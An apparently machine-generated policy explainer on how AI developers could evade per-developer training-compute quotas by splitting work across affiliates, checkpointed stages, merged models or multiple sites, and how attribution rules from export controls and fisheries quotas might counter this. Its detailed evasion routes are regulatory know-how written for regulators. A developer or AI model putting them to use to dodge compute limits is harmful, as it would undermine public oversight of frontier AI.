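# Evading per-developer compute quotas: affiliates, split runs, merged models and multi-site training

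## What a per-developer compute quota limits and why splitting pays

A per-developer compute quota is a legal limit on how much computation one licensed AI developer may use to train models, either in a single training run or over a set period such as a year. It is one of several ideas for slowing, or "pacing", the development of the most capable AI systems. Quotas are attractive because a regulator can count computation far more easily than it can measure danger or capability. But a developer can evade a quota by splitting the work among companies, stages, models or sites, so that each part stays under the limit even though the total exceeds it. An official who writes or audits a quota therefore has to decide in advance which parts to add back together.

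### The units

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, through an enormous amount of arithmetic. This arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Chips differ in speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second then corresponds to the car's speed.

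A training run is all the computation that produces one model's weights. Most of it has usually gone into pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Later stages adapt the model, for instance by rewarding it for solving tasks. A regulator has to decide whether these stages count toward the quota, and a developer close to its limit would benefit if they didn't.

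A licence here is a regulator's permission to train models above some size. The developer that holds it, the licensee, also receives a compute quota, and the regulator counts the licensee's training against that quota.

Pistillo and colleagues list several reasons why training computation suits regulators. Developers cannot train without it, it is objective and quantifiable, they can estimate it before they start, and others can verify it afterwards. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that computation tracks risk only loosely, and that better algorithms can reduce the amount a strong model needs. They advise treating a compute figure as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, not as an end in itself. A quota puts more weight on the measure. If a regulator miscounts under a reporting threshold, a developer files an unnecessary report or skips a necessary one, whereas under a quota the same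 mistake decides whether the developer may train the model at all.

### One run, one year, or one stock of chips

Suppose a licensee has a yearly quota of 10^26 FLOP and wants to train a single model with 3×10^26 FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on taking office, and California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, both set a threshold of 10^26 operations. Crossing it brought extra duties under both texts, but neither capped how much compute a developer could use.

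If an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip commonly used as a yardstick of AI capacity, does about 4×10^14 useful operations a second during training, it does about 3.5×10^21 in 100 days. The real rate varies with the software and the network, so these figures are approximate. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days. The run that the developer wants takes about 87,000 chips for 100 days, or 29,000 chips for 300.

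People who talk about "limiting compute" may mean any of three limits, and the example comes out differently under each.

A yearly limit caps the total compute a developer can use for training in twelve months. At 10^26 a year, the developer cannot finish its large run this year. It can lawfully spread the run over three years, but this causes a long delay.

Under a per-run limit, the regulator caps the compute for each model instead. If the cap is 10^26, the developer cannot train the 3×10^26 model however long it waits, but it can train ten or even thirty models of 10^26 in the same year.

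A limit on the number of chips a developer holds caps how fast it can compute, but neither of these amounts. With 29,000 H100-equivalents (any mix of chips with the capacity of 29,000 H100s), the developer needs 300 days for the large run. If it keeps the chips busy all year, it can perform about 3.65×10^26 FLOP, more than three times the yearly quota. To match the yearly quota, the regulator would have to set the limit near 7,900 H100-equivalents. But the same chips also run finished models for customers, which is called inference, and a company with a large business may need many more than 7,900 for that alone.

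One advantage of a chip limit is that an inspector can count chips. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, draws a parallel with the SALT treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which capped missiles because satellites could count them. The column argues that a data centre training a new model looks from outside "exactly like one answering questions about recipes". It offers no technical evidence for this strong claim, but it is fair to contrast chips, which sit in a building, with training compute. To establish how many FLOP a company spent on training last spring, an auditor needs records they can trust.

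### How things stand

As far as public sources show, no government had a per-developer training quota in force by early December 2026, though the evidence is partly indirect. The compute thresholds that Pistillo and colleagues describe in American and European rules trigger reporting, capability evaluations and incident monitoring, but do not cap how much a developer can train. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, the podcast host Rodriguez described the position in autumn 2026 as "basically letting the companies race ahead" and trusting them to brake if things get dangerous.

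The idea of a limit gained ground that year. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and other AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the U.S. government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The full text, which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, asks only for American support for an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools". It names no compute limit or any other particular tool, and the signatories would have struggled to agree on one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam wrote that he did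 not know what form the tools should take, while John Schulman of Thinking Machines preferred that the laboratories design them voluntarily before the government steps in.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every leading company admit outside evaluators with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and that democratic governments also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. For the second step, according to a client note by the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that companies could limit the amount of training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. The note gives no FLOP figure or per-developer share. The New Indian Express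 adds that Amodei conceded that limits on inputs may be "gameable", and splitting is an obvious way to game them. An Associated Press report in The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* says his hardest proposals for international agreement include a "speed limit" on AI that builds improved versions of itself. That would limit the rate of progress but would do little to define how much any one company may train.

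Holland & Knight's main concern is antitrust law. If competing laboratories agree among themselves to train less, an American court could treat the agreement as a restriction of output, and such agreements are illegal whatever the justification if restricting output is their sole purpose. Amodei calls for government mediation or antitrust waivers in a footnote. Any compute quota is therefore more likely to come from a legislature or a regulator than from a pact among companies.

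By the end of November Amodei had moved towards legislation, though still without a quota. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out five principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists them: risk assessments before training or internal use, independent tests with government power to block a model, embedded evaluators, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before continuing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had meanwhile proposed a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI outright.

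The closest of these proposals to a quota is *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of ideas that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026. It would require each company to devote a minimum share of its compute, perhaps 70%, to serving outside customers, and another share, perhaps 25%, to safety research that it publishes. About 5% would remain for making models more capable. The rule limits how a company divides its compute, so a company with ten times the chips could use ten times as much compute on new models.

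### Why splitting pays

Under a flat quota of q per licence, a group of companies that holds N licences may use N×q in total. A run of size R therefore needs at least R/q licences, rounded up. The developer in the example needs 3×10^26 FLOP and has a quota of 10^26, so it needs three licences.

Extra licences are not free, of course. Write V(x) for the value to the developer of a model trained with x FLOP, and c for the yearly cost of keeping up one more licensed company, with its own staff and filings. Let L be what the developer loses by doing the work in pieces, since a divided run may be slower or give a worse model. Let p be the chance that the regulator catches the arrangement, and F the penalty. Splitting then pays when

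V(Nq) − V(q) > (N − 1)c + L + pF.

The left side is the extra value of the larger model over the one the quota allows. For a company at the frontier, that may be a very large sum, and c is small by comparison. The final text of SB 1047 covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, which gives some idea of the money at stake near 10^26 operations. A developer willing to spend several times that amount will not be deterred by the cost of running two more companies. If L is also small, only pF could deter the developer, and F is zero when the arrangement is legal.

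This is also why experience with reporting thresholds is a poor guide to how developers would behave under a quota. Splitting a run to get round a quota lets a company train a model it otherwise couldn't, while splitting one to stay under a threshold only avoids some reports and evaluations.

The regulator can try to change each term in the inequality. Audits raise p, and an ownership test, which treats linked companies as one developer, pushes N back towards one. If developers have to buy their quota at auction, the second and third allowances cost money, which raises c. Limiting how well a model predicts text (its perplexity) instead of limiting FLOP would remove much of the reason to split the computation.

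Much of the incentive to split comes from the flat allowance. Splitting gains nothing under the AI Futures Project's share rule, which limits the percentage of its chips a company may use on new models. If the limit is 5%, a company with 100,000 chips may use 5,000. If it splits into four companies with 25,000 chips each, each may use 1,250, and the total is still 5,000.

A share rule has its own gap, however, as the AI Futures Project points out. A laboratory could have an outside company generate synthetic training data, or run practice attempts for reinforcement learning and send back the graded results. That work would count as service to an outside customer even though its product went straight into the laboratory's next model. The group tentatively suggests that laboratories agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data. A flat FLOP quota has the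 same gap. The outside company may have no owner in common with the laboratory, in which case a regulator who looks only for affiliates (companies linked by ownership or control) will miss the arrangement.

### Four routes and three limits

How much a split achieves depends on which limit the regulator has chosen. The table covers three limits, each without special rules against splitting: 10^26 FLOP per run, 10^26 FLOP per licensee per year, and 29,000 H100-equivalents per licensee. In every row the developer wants 3×10^26 FLOP.

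| Route | Limit on one run | Limit on a developer's yearly total | Limit on chips held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies: three affiliates, each with its own licence | Intact, if the regulator adds up everything behind one model | Defeated: 3×10^26 among them | Defeated: each may hold 29,000 |
| Several stages: stop, save the model, resume as a "new" run | Defeated, if each stage counts as a run | Intact | Intact |
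| Several models: train three and combine them | Defeated, if only the separate runs count | Intact | Intact |
| Several sites: one run across distant data centres | Intact, unless the regulator counts site by site | Intact, unless the regulator counts site by site | Defeated only if the limit applies to each site |

Under a yearly quota, using several companies is the only evasion route that works by itself. However, three affiliates with 10^26 FLOP each can only train three models of that size, not the single 3×10^26 FLOP model the developer wants.

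To get that model, the group has to join the pieces, and the other routes are ways of doing so. One affiliate can train the model up to a checkpoint, a saved copy from which training can continue, and pass it to the next. Alternatively, each affiliate can train its own model, after which the group combines the weights (model merging) or trains one model on the outputs of the others (distillation). All three can also train the same model at once from different places, using methods that require distant groups of chips to exchange updates only occasionally. Some of these routes work better than others. A merged model may be much worse than one produced by a single run of 3×10^26, in which case L is large and merging is much less attractive.

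In each combination, every affiliate's account shows 10^26 FLOP, exactly what its licence permits, so an audit that checks each licensee separately will pass all three. An auditor can find the excess only by adding up the computation behind the finished model or by noticing that the three companies are affiliated.

Multi-site training differs slightly from the other methods because it mainly makes a run harder to detect. If a regulator counts all of a run's compute wherever it takes place, every limit still applies on paper when the developer spreads the run over three data centres. In practice, though, three clusters of 29,000 chips that look unrelated are easier to overlook than one cluster of 87,000.

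### Restructuring, avoidance and concealment

Some restructuring in response to a quota is plainly lawful and does not undermine it. The developer in the example could shrink its run to 10^26 or spread it over three years. It could also buy a rival that has its own customers, staff and licence, tell the regulator, and accept whatever quota the rules give the combined company.

Avoidance is harder to classify. In this case the developer sets up two new companies to gain two more licences, truthfully declares that it owns them, and uses all three allowances on one model. If the law gives each licensed company a quota and has no further rule, the arrangement is legal and the fault lies in the drafting. The regulator's remedy is a better attribution rule, which determines whose quota a company's use counts against, or a general provision that lets it disregard arrangements whose only purpose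 is to multiply quota.

Concealment starts when the regulator receives false or incomplete facts. The same two companies might be registered to nominee owners, or the developer might leave a cluster out of its return. Better drafting of the rule does little against this, because the developer is already breaking it. The regulator needs evidence from sources other than the developer, and penalties large enough to matter to a company that can afford runs of this size.

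Researchers use the term "compute structuring" for dividing or altering computing jobs to escape regulation, whether by avoidance or concealment. The term comes from banking, where structuring means breaking a cash deposit into sums too small for the bank to report. American law makes that a crime in itself, even when the money is legal and every deposit slip is accurate. A legislature could likewise forbid splitting compute for the purpose of exceeding a quota. The regulator would then have to prove purpose, which is difficult when companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to own subsidiaries, stop and restart runs, and build at more than one site.

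## Deciding which companies count as one developer

A good attribution rule counts the training compute of affiliated companies against one quota, so the regulator does not need to prove why a group has several companies. The regulator still has to establish that the companies are affiliates, and there are several legal tests for that. The tests mostly give the same answer for simple corporate groups, but they give different answers for the looser arrangements that a developer short of quota might use.

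### Five ways to link companies

The simplest test is ownership share. The regulator counts a company's compute toward the quota of whoever owns more than a set fraction of the company, usually half. If companies file honestly, an official can settle an ordinary case from a share register in an afternoon. But a developer that knows the threshold can keep its stake just below it, and a 49% holder may have all the influence it wants.

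Shares can be a poor guide to who runs an AI company. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, its non-profit foundation held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, yet the foundation appoints the board. Under a 50% ownership test, neither would count as OpenAI's owner. Under a 25% test, OpenAI would share a compute quota with Microsoft, which trains its own models.

To apply an ultimate-parent test, the regulator follows majority holdings upwards until it reaches a company that no other company controls. All the companies beneath it share one quota. This correctly groups sister companies that hold no shares in each other. But the test doesn't trace ownership to individuals, so someone who personally owns two AI developers would keep two quotas.

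Under a beneficial-owner test, the regulator traces ownership to the people who ultimately own a company, including any who hide behind nominees. The European Union already treats importers of refrigerant gases with the same beneficial owner as one company when it allocates quotas. The test costs more to apply, since the owner may sit behind companies in several countries whose records the regulator cannot check. It also doesn't work for companies with many small shareholdings. Registers commonly list only people who hold more than about 25% of a company, and a company on the stock market may have no such person.

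Under a control test, the regulator looks for the power to direct decisions: who can appoint the directors, veto the budget or dismiss the chief executive. This test correctly identifies OpenAI's foundation as controlling the company. But to apply it, officials have to read shareholder agreements, board rules and loan terms, and the companies' lawyers will dispute their reading. An honest developer may not know whether it has one quota or two until the regulator rules.

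Finally, the regulator can ignore ownership and ask whether companies act together. Evidence might include shared research staff, weights that pass from one company to another, common funding, or training on the same reserved chips. California's vetoed SB 1047 took a version of this approach by defining a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". This is the only test here that reaches companies with no corporate link, but it also needs the most evidence, much of it ambiguous. Rival laboratories also rent from the same cloud providers, hire each other's staff and build on the same openly published models. A regulator would have to treat an exchange of unpublished weights as much stronger evidence than a shared cloud provider.

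### A 50% line, with the stakes added up

American export controls come closest to a real-world trial of these tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organisations that exporters may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. Before September 2025, those restrictions did not automatically apply to a listed company's subsidiaries.

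BIS published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025, extending the restrictions to any company in which listed entities hold at least 50%, "directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate" (BIS, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025).

Suppose listed company A holds 30% of a chip buyer, listed company B holds 25%, and unlisted investors hold the rest. Neither A nor B holds half, but together they hold 55%, so the buyer needs a licence even if A and B are unconnected.

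BIS also counts indirect holdings, in a way that favours the regulator. Suppose a restricted company, A, owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 50% of a chip buyer. A's economic interest in the buyer is only 30% (0.6 × 0.5). But A's ownership makes the holding company restricted too, and BIS counts the stakes of such companies in the same way as those of listed ones. The holding company's whole 50% therefore counts, which is enough to restrict the buyer.

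A quota regulator could borrow the practice of adding owners' stakes together. For example, two licensees might each hold 49% of a joint company, with a bank holding the other 2%. Under a test that looks only for a single owner with at least 50%, the company would count as independent and could apply for its own licence, giving the partners another 10^26 FLOP between them. Adding the licensees' stakes together brings their share to 98%, so the company would get no separate quota.

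An export regulator such as BIS only has to decide whether a buyer needs a licence, but a quota regulator must also decide whose quota the compute counts against. If two developers form a joint company, the regulator could count half of its compute against each partner's quota, or all of it against both. The choice has large effects when companies pool their quotas.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for only about six weeks, so there is little evidence of how well it would have worked. BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025, after the United States and China agreed to a trade truce. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

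BIS estimated that a year without the Affiliates Rule would mean 245 fewer licence applications. At its own figure of 29.7 minutes for each electronic form, that saves only about 120 hours of form-filling. The estimate leaves out the larger job of tracing every customer's owners, including those of customers who turn out to have no connection to the list, and repeating the work as shares change hands. A quota regulator would have a smaller task, because it would probably deal with some dozens of licensees, whereas the Affiliates Rule affected exporters with customers all over the world.

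### When the company rents its chips

An ownership test for chip buyers does not cover companies that rent computing time. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly say whether this covered renting out time on a chip. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose in the ranking of chip importers, and that data centres there sold computing time to customers in China.

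BIS responded with an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and binds companies while the agency is still taking comments. In the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said it aimed to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing chip controls.

The rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power, directly or indirectly, "to or for" a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. "Knowledge" in American export law includes awareness of a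 high probability, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by failing to ask.

If a data centre starts to serve restricted companies on this scale after the sale, its owner or operator must get a licence for the chips it already has. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the rule leaves open which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

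#### How much compute is "significant"

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP, BIS's measure of chip capacity, is roughly a chip's top speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. TechCrunch puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

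At the useful speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s do about 9.5×10^24 FLOP in a year, just under a tenth of the example's yearly quota of 10^26. A quota regulator who adopted the threshold would learn of a tenant long before it could finish a quota-sized run at one site.

BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. On that description, BIS does not add up everything one customer rents. A company with 700 H100s at each of eleven unconnected operators would have about 9.7×10^25 FLOP a year, almost a full quota, without crossing the threshold at any of them. If it used all eleven sites to train one model, BIS might well call them linked, but no single operator would necessarily know about the others. A quota requires a total for each customer, so someone has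 to receive reports from every provider.

The rule's preamble is also inconsistent about whose use to add together. BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another, and the law firms' summaries are split in the same way. If two unrelated Chinese tenants each have 400 H100s in one building, it is unclear whether each stays under the threshold or they cross it together. This ambiguity is tolerable in a blacklist but would make a quota unworkable, because adding unrelated companies together would count each one's training against the other's quota.

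BIS once planned something closer to a per-company quota. The Biden administration's January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule included a licence exception for up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips per recipient per calendar year, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* explains. That is nearly 1,700 H100s by TechCrunch's conversion. A buyer with four subsidiaries would have had a reason to order through all of them, unless BIS treated the four as one recipient. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so nobody learned how buyers would have behaved. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the November rule removed the exception.

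#### Parents, intermediaries and silence

The ultimate-parent test predates November. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*, BIS had already reminded exporters that the test still applied to chip sales, despite the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. Suppliers must now also check their customers for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the restricted countries, which covers much more than an ultimate parent. A customer with a 30% Chinese shareholder is not restricted for that reason alone, but its supplier should know about the shareholder. A quota regulator could similarly require licensees to report every sizeable stake, board right and compute contract, while combining accounts only in the clear cases.

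The words "to or for" extend the control to intermediaries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads them as covering customers that train or provide models for restricted companies, even if the customer has no restricted owner. Suppliers may therefore need information about their customers' customers, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to it.

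Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips for data centres in South-East Asia, and its role as an intermediary is disputed. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get round export controls. Megaspeed had separated from a Chinese gaming business two years earlier. Nvidia said at the time of the report that it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips, and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders.

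Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang stepped down in November 2026. The Vanguard USA, relaying TechCrunch, linked his departure to a scandal over a person alleged to have spied for China and to have ties to Megaspeed, a company the American government had reportedly wanted to put on a restricted list. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the remote-access rule the first policy response to the scandal.

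These are allegations and reports of an investigation, not findings that Megaspeed broke the law or acted for a Chinese company. But if Nvidia's account of the shareholders was right, an ownership test would have cleared Megaspeed even if the suspicions were true. To check the suspicions, an investigator would need to know who used the chips and for what.

BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the checks that data centres make on their customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier has a red flag that it must resolve before going ahead. Katten goes further, saying that the supplier is then presumed to know of a prohibited use. On that reading, the missing information is enough to mean the supplier needs a licence, whereas on the milder reading the supplier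 could still resolve the red flag with evidence from elsewhere.

Under a similar default, any large block of compute that a provider will not explain could count against the provider's own quota. Some of the biggest cloud providers also train frontier models, so they would have a strong reason to explain it. A provider with no quota would need a different penalty. The section on detection covers how providers check customers.

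#### Exempting a purpose

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes as systems that suggest products, services or content based on data such as users' past purchases and search history. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Anyone who relies on the exemption must report this to BIS.

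A quota on training would need a similar but much larger exemption for inference. The exemption would depend on how customers describe their work, and a customer could gain a great deal of money by describing training as inference. An auditor can later check a customer's report to the regulator against logs, but the report alone does not prove that the description is true.

#### The question of authority

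BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered rented computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill called the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate such services. A legislature can avoid this dispute by writing a compute quota that limits the computation a developer uses, whoever owns the chips.

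### What California and New York add up

Two American states already have affiliate clauses in their frontier AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. The definition is based on control and sets no ownership percentage.

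The clause stops a laboratory from escaping the duties by booking its revenue in a sister company, but it combines only the affiliates' revenue, not their compute. Only a model's own training, including later fine-tuning, counts toward the 10^26-operation threshold. If three affiliates each train a separate model with 9×10^25 operations, none of them is a frontier developer, whatever the group's combined revenue.

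New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it close to the Californian law, and it now has the same revenue test, which includes affiliates. The version passed in 2025 counted only a developer's own spending on training compute, not its affiliates'. It did have a useful rule for contractors, under which anyone who received all of a developer's intellectual property in a model also took over the developer's responsibilities.

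A quota law could take its definition of an affiliate from SB 53 almost unchanged. It would have to use that definition to add up affiliates' FLOP, which neither state does.

### Five structures under five tests

The table applies each test to five arrangements. It assumes a 50% line for ownership share, and assumes that the regulator has the facts.

| Structure | Ownership share | Ultimate parent | Beneficial owner | Power to direct decisions | Acting together |
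|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned subsidiary | One account | One account | One account, if the parent has an identifiable owner | One account | One account |
| Joint venture, 49/51 | 51% partner pays | 51% partner's group pays | Depends on who owns the partners | Both pay, if the 49% partner has real vetoes | Both pay, if both supply staff or chips or take the weights |
| Spin-out on its former parent's compute | Separate | Separate | One account only if the same person has a large stake in both | Depends on the compute contract | Probably one account |
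| Training contractor | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate companies, though the client directs the run | Client pays for the run |
| Three licensees pooling quota for one model | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Joint run |

Wholly owned subsidiaries are the easy case. The developer that set up two more companies to get 3×10^26 FLOP would have only one quota under almost any of these tests. This removes the cheapest method of evasion.

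In the joint venture, the ownership and parent tests charge all the compute to the 51% partner. Nobody gains an extra quota, so the total allowed compute doesn't rise. But the 49% partner may get a copy of the model without using any of its own quota. The regulator can deal with this by charging everyone who receives the weights.

Spin-outs are harder to classify. Suppose a licensee sells 80% of its research arm to outside investors and leases the new company 8,000 chips, about enough for a yearly quota of 10^26. The new company might be a real start-up, or it might give its former parent a second quota. The ownership tests give the same result either way. The lease terms would help, such as whether the start-up pays a market price, whether it may rent elsewhere, and whether the former parent has rights to the models. Relying on the former parent for compute proves little by itself, because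 independent laboratories often rent from large technology companies that train their own models. A legislature could make a spin-out share its former parent's quota for a few years unless it shows that it is independent. This would at least put the burden of proof on the company that has the documents.

A training contractor has no corporate link with its client, so ownership tests don't connect the two. BIS's "to or for" wording works better, because the regulator can count a model the contractor trains for a licensee against that licensee's quota without counting the contractor's other work. The wording might also extend to a contractor that only supplies synthetic data or graded practice attempts for a licensee's next model. Such a contractor may sell the same data to several laboratories, so the law would have to either divide the contractor's FLOP among them or count the full amount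 against each.

Three companies with genuine licences can pool their quotas to train one model without breaking any of the ownership tests. For example, each could declare a third of a 3×10^26 FLOP training run. This defeats a quota meant to limit the size of individual models. If the quota is meant to limit the industry's total training, however, the regulator has little to object to, because pooling does not change the total.

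### What broad tests cost

Any broader definition of a single developer also covers companies that have done nothing wrong, such as passive investors. Google owned 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights or a board seat, according to court filings that The New York Times reported in March 2025. With a 10% ownership threshold and no exception for passive holdings, these two rivals would have to share one quota.

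A low ownership threshold is more harmful if the law also links companies through a common shareholder. If a pension fund held 10% of each of four developers, the four would have to share one quota of 10^26 FLOP instead of having 10^26 each, even though the fund may have no role in their technical work. Developers would respond by refusing large investors, which would hurt young laboratories more than companies that can pay for their own chips. I therefore think a low ownership threshold is a poor way to catch disguised affiliates, and that requiring companies to report stakes of 10% or more, combined with a control test, would catch them with less damage.

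Joint research raises a different problem, because the collaborators really are acting together. Suppose three licensees want to train a shared model for medical research with 6×10^25 FLOP. The regulator could treat them as a single developer, which would leave them one quota among three for the rest of the year. It could count the whole run against each company's quota, so that a 6×10^25 FLOP project uses up 1.8×10^26 FLOP of quota. Or it could count a third of the run, 2×10^25 FLOP, against each quota, so that the total matches the compute used.

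The last method is the fairest for a modest project, but it also allows the pooled 3×10^26 model. A workable compromise is to divide the charge among the participants if the whole run would fit within one licensee's quota, and to charge the full run to every participant if it would not. Each partner in the medical model is then charged 2×10^25. Each partner in the 3×10^26 model is charged the full 3×10^26, which none of them has available. This rule links companies only for the run they share, so if the regulator wrongly finds that two companies acted together, they lose part of one project and their other training is unaffected.

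Collaborators would want to know before they start whether they would count as one developer. Competition authorities give advance rulings on mergers, and a quota regulator could do the same for joint runs, spin-outs and large investments. It would have to rule quickly, because a laboratory that waits six months to learn whether its partner's compute counts toward its quota may lose most of the model's value. Some laboratories would abandon lawful projects to avoid the wait.

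## How fishing quota owners got round holding limits

Since the 1990s, fisheries regulators have been deciding which companies to treat as one owner. They have applied several of the tests from the last section to real companies, some of which stood to gain from any loophole.

The usual system is the individual transferable quota. Officials set a total allowable catch for each stock of fish every year, and each quota holder may land a fixed share of it. A holder with a 1% share may land 20,000 pounds when the total is 2 million pounds, and 10,000 when it is 1 million. The holder can sell the share, or keep it and lease out the right to land one year's pounds.

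Because quota holders can sell their shares, the shares tend to end up with fewer companies. This saves money, since fewer boats can catch the same amount of fish, but it also worries regulators. In New England, the regional fishery council hired Compass Lexecon to advise on a limit. The consultants defined an excessive share as one that lets its owner influence the price of fish or leased quota, according to the Federal Register's *Fisheries of the Northeastern United States*.

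When Iceland's parliament capped holdings in 1998, it worried that a few owners might gain too much power over the state and their workers, and that newcomers could enter only by buying out somebody who already fished. It also expected ordinary competition law to apply only at a much higher concentration than it was willing to accept. *Umsögn Samkeppniseftirlitsins* (2025), the opinion of Iceland's competition regulator (Samkeppniseftirlitið) on a later bill, describes these concerns.

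### Alaska: low limits and two ways to count a part-owner

Alaska's halibut and sablefish limits are very low. In 2025 one person could use at most 1% of all sablefish quota and 0.5% of the halibut quota in the three areas from south-eastern Alaska to the western Gulf, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Quota Share Use Caps And Vessel IFQ Caps* (2025). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limitations on use of QS and IFQ* (2004) addresses splitting by barring any person from using, "individually or collectively", more than 3,229,721 units of sablefish quota, unless they received more in the initial allocation. The figure was the same in 2025.

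"Collectively" means that the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), the federal agency in charge, adds the quota a person holds through companies to the quota that person holds directly. NOAA, its parent agency, describes two ways to calculate the total. Under the "10-percent rule", all of a company's quota counts toward the total of anyone who owns at least 10% of the company. Under the "individual and collective" rule, only a share of the quota proportional to the person's stake counts.

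Suppose the limit is 1% of a stock, and a fisherman holds 0.6% in his own name and owns 40% of a company that holds another 0.8%. NMFS would count his holdings as 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.92% under the proportional method, which is within the limit, but as 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4% under the 10-percent rule, which is over it.

Either method stops an owner from getting round the limit by splitting quota among wholly owned companies, because the companies' holdings are added together. The proportional method works less well when a 40% owner in practice decides how the company fishes, because it counts only 40% of the company's quota towards his limit unless the agency can establish control.

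The 10% rule has the opposite fault of counting too much quota. NMFS once applied it to the community groups that hold quota for villages in western Alaska. These groups also bought into boats and processing plants, so a minority stake could cause all of a company's quota to be counted as a village's. NMFS stopped using the rule for them after Congress revised the fisheries act in 2006. For everyone else, the definition of affiliation in the crab fisheries still uses the 10% threshold, according to the current eCFR (the government's online text of federal regulations). It also links two companies if a third owns 10% of both.

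For crab, the limit on fishing quota is 1% in the main fisheries, again applied "individually or collectively" and with an exception for initial allocations, according to the eCFR. Companies that hold crab quota file a list of their owners every year so that the agency can add up each person's holdings. According to an older copy of the rule on Chan Robles, a legal website, the list must trace ownership down to individual people and give each one's percentage.

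Alaska also limits how much halibut each boat can land. In 2025 the limit was 0.5% of the total catch under the quota programme, or 70,250 of 14,050,000 pounds. Exemptions aside, landing the whole catch therefore takes at least 200 boats. An owner who hid three companies behind relatives might escape the limit on holdings, but would still need enough boats to land the fish.

### New England: strict counting under a loose limit

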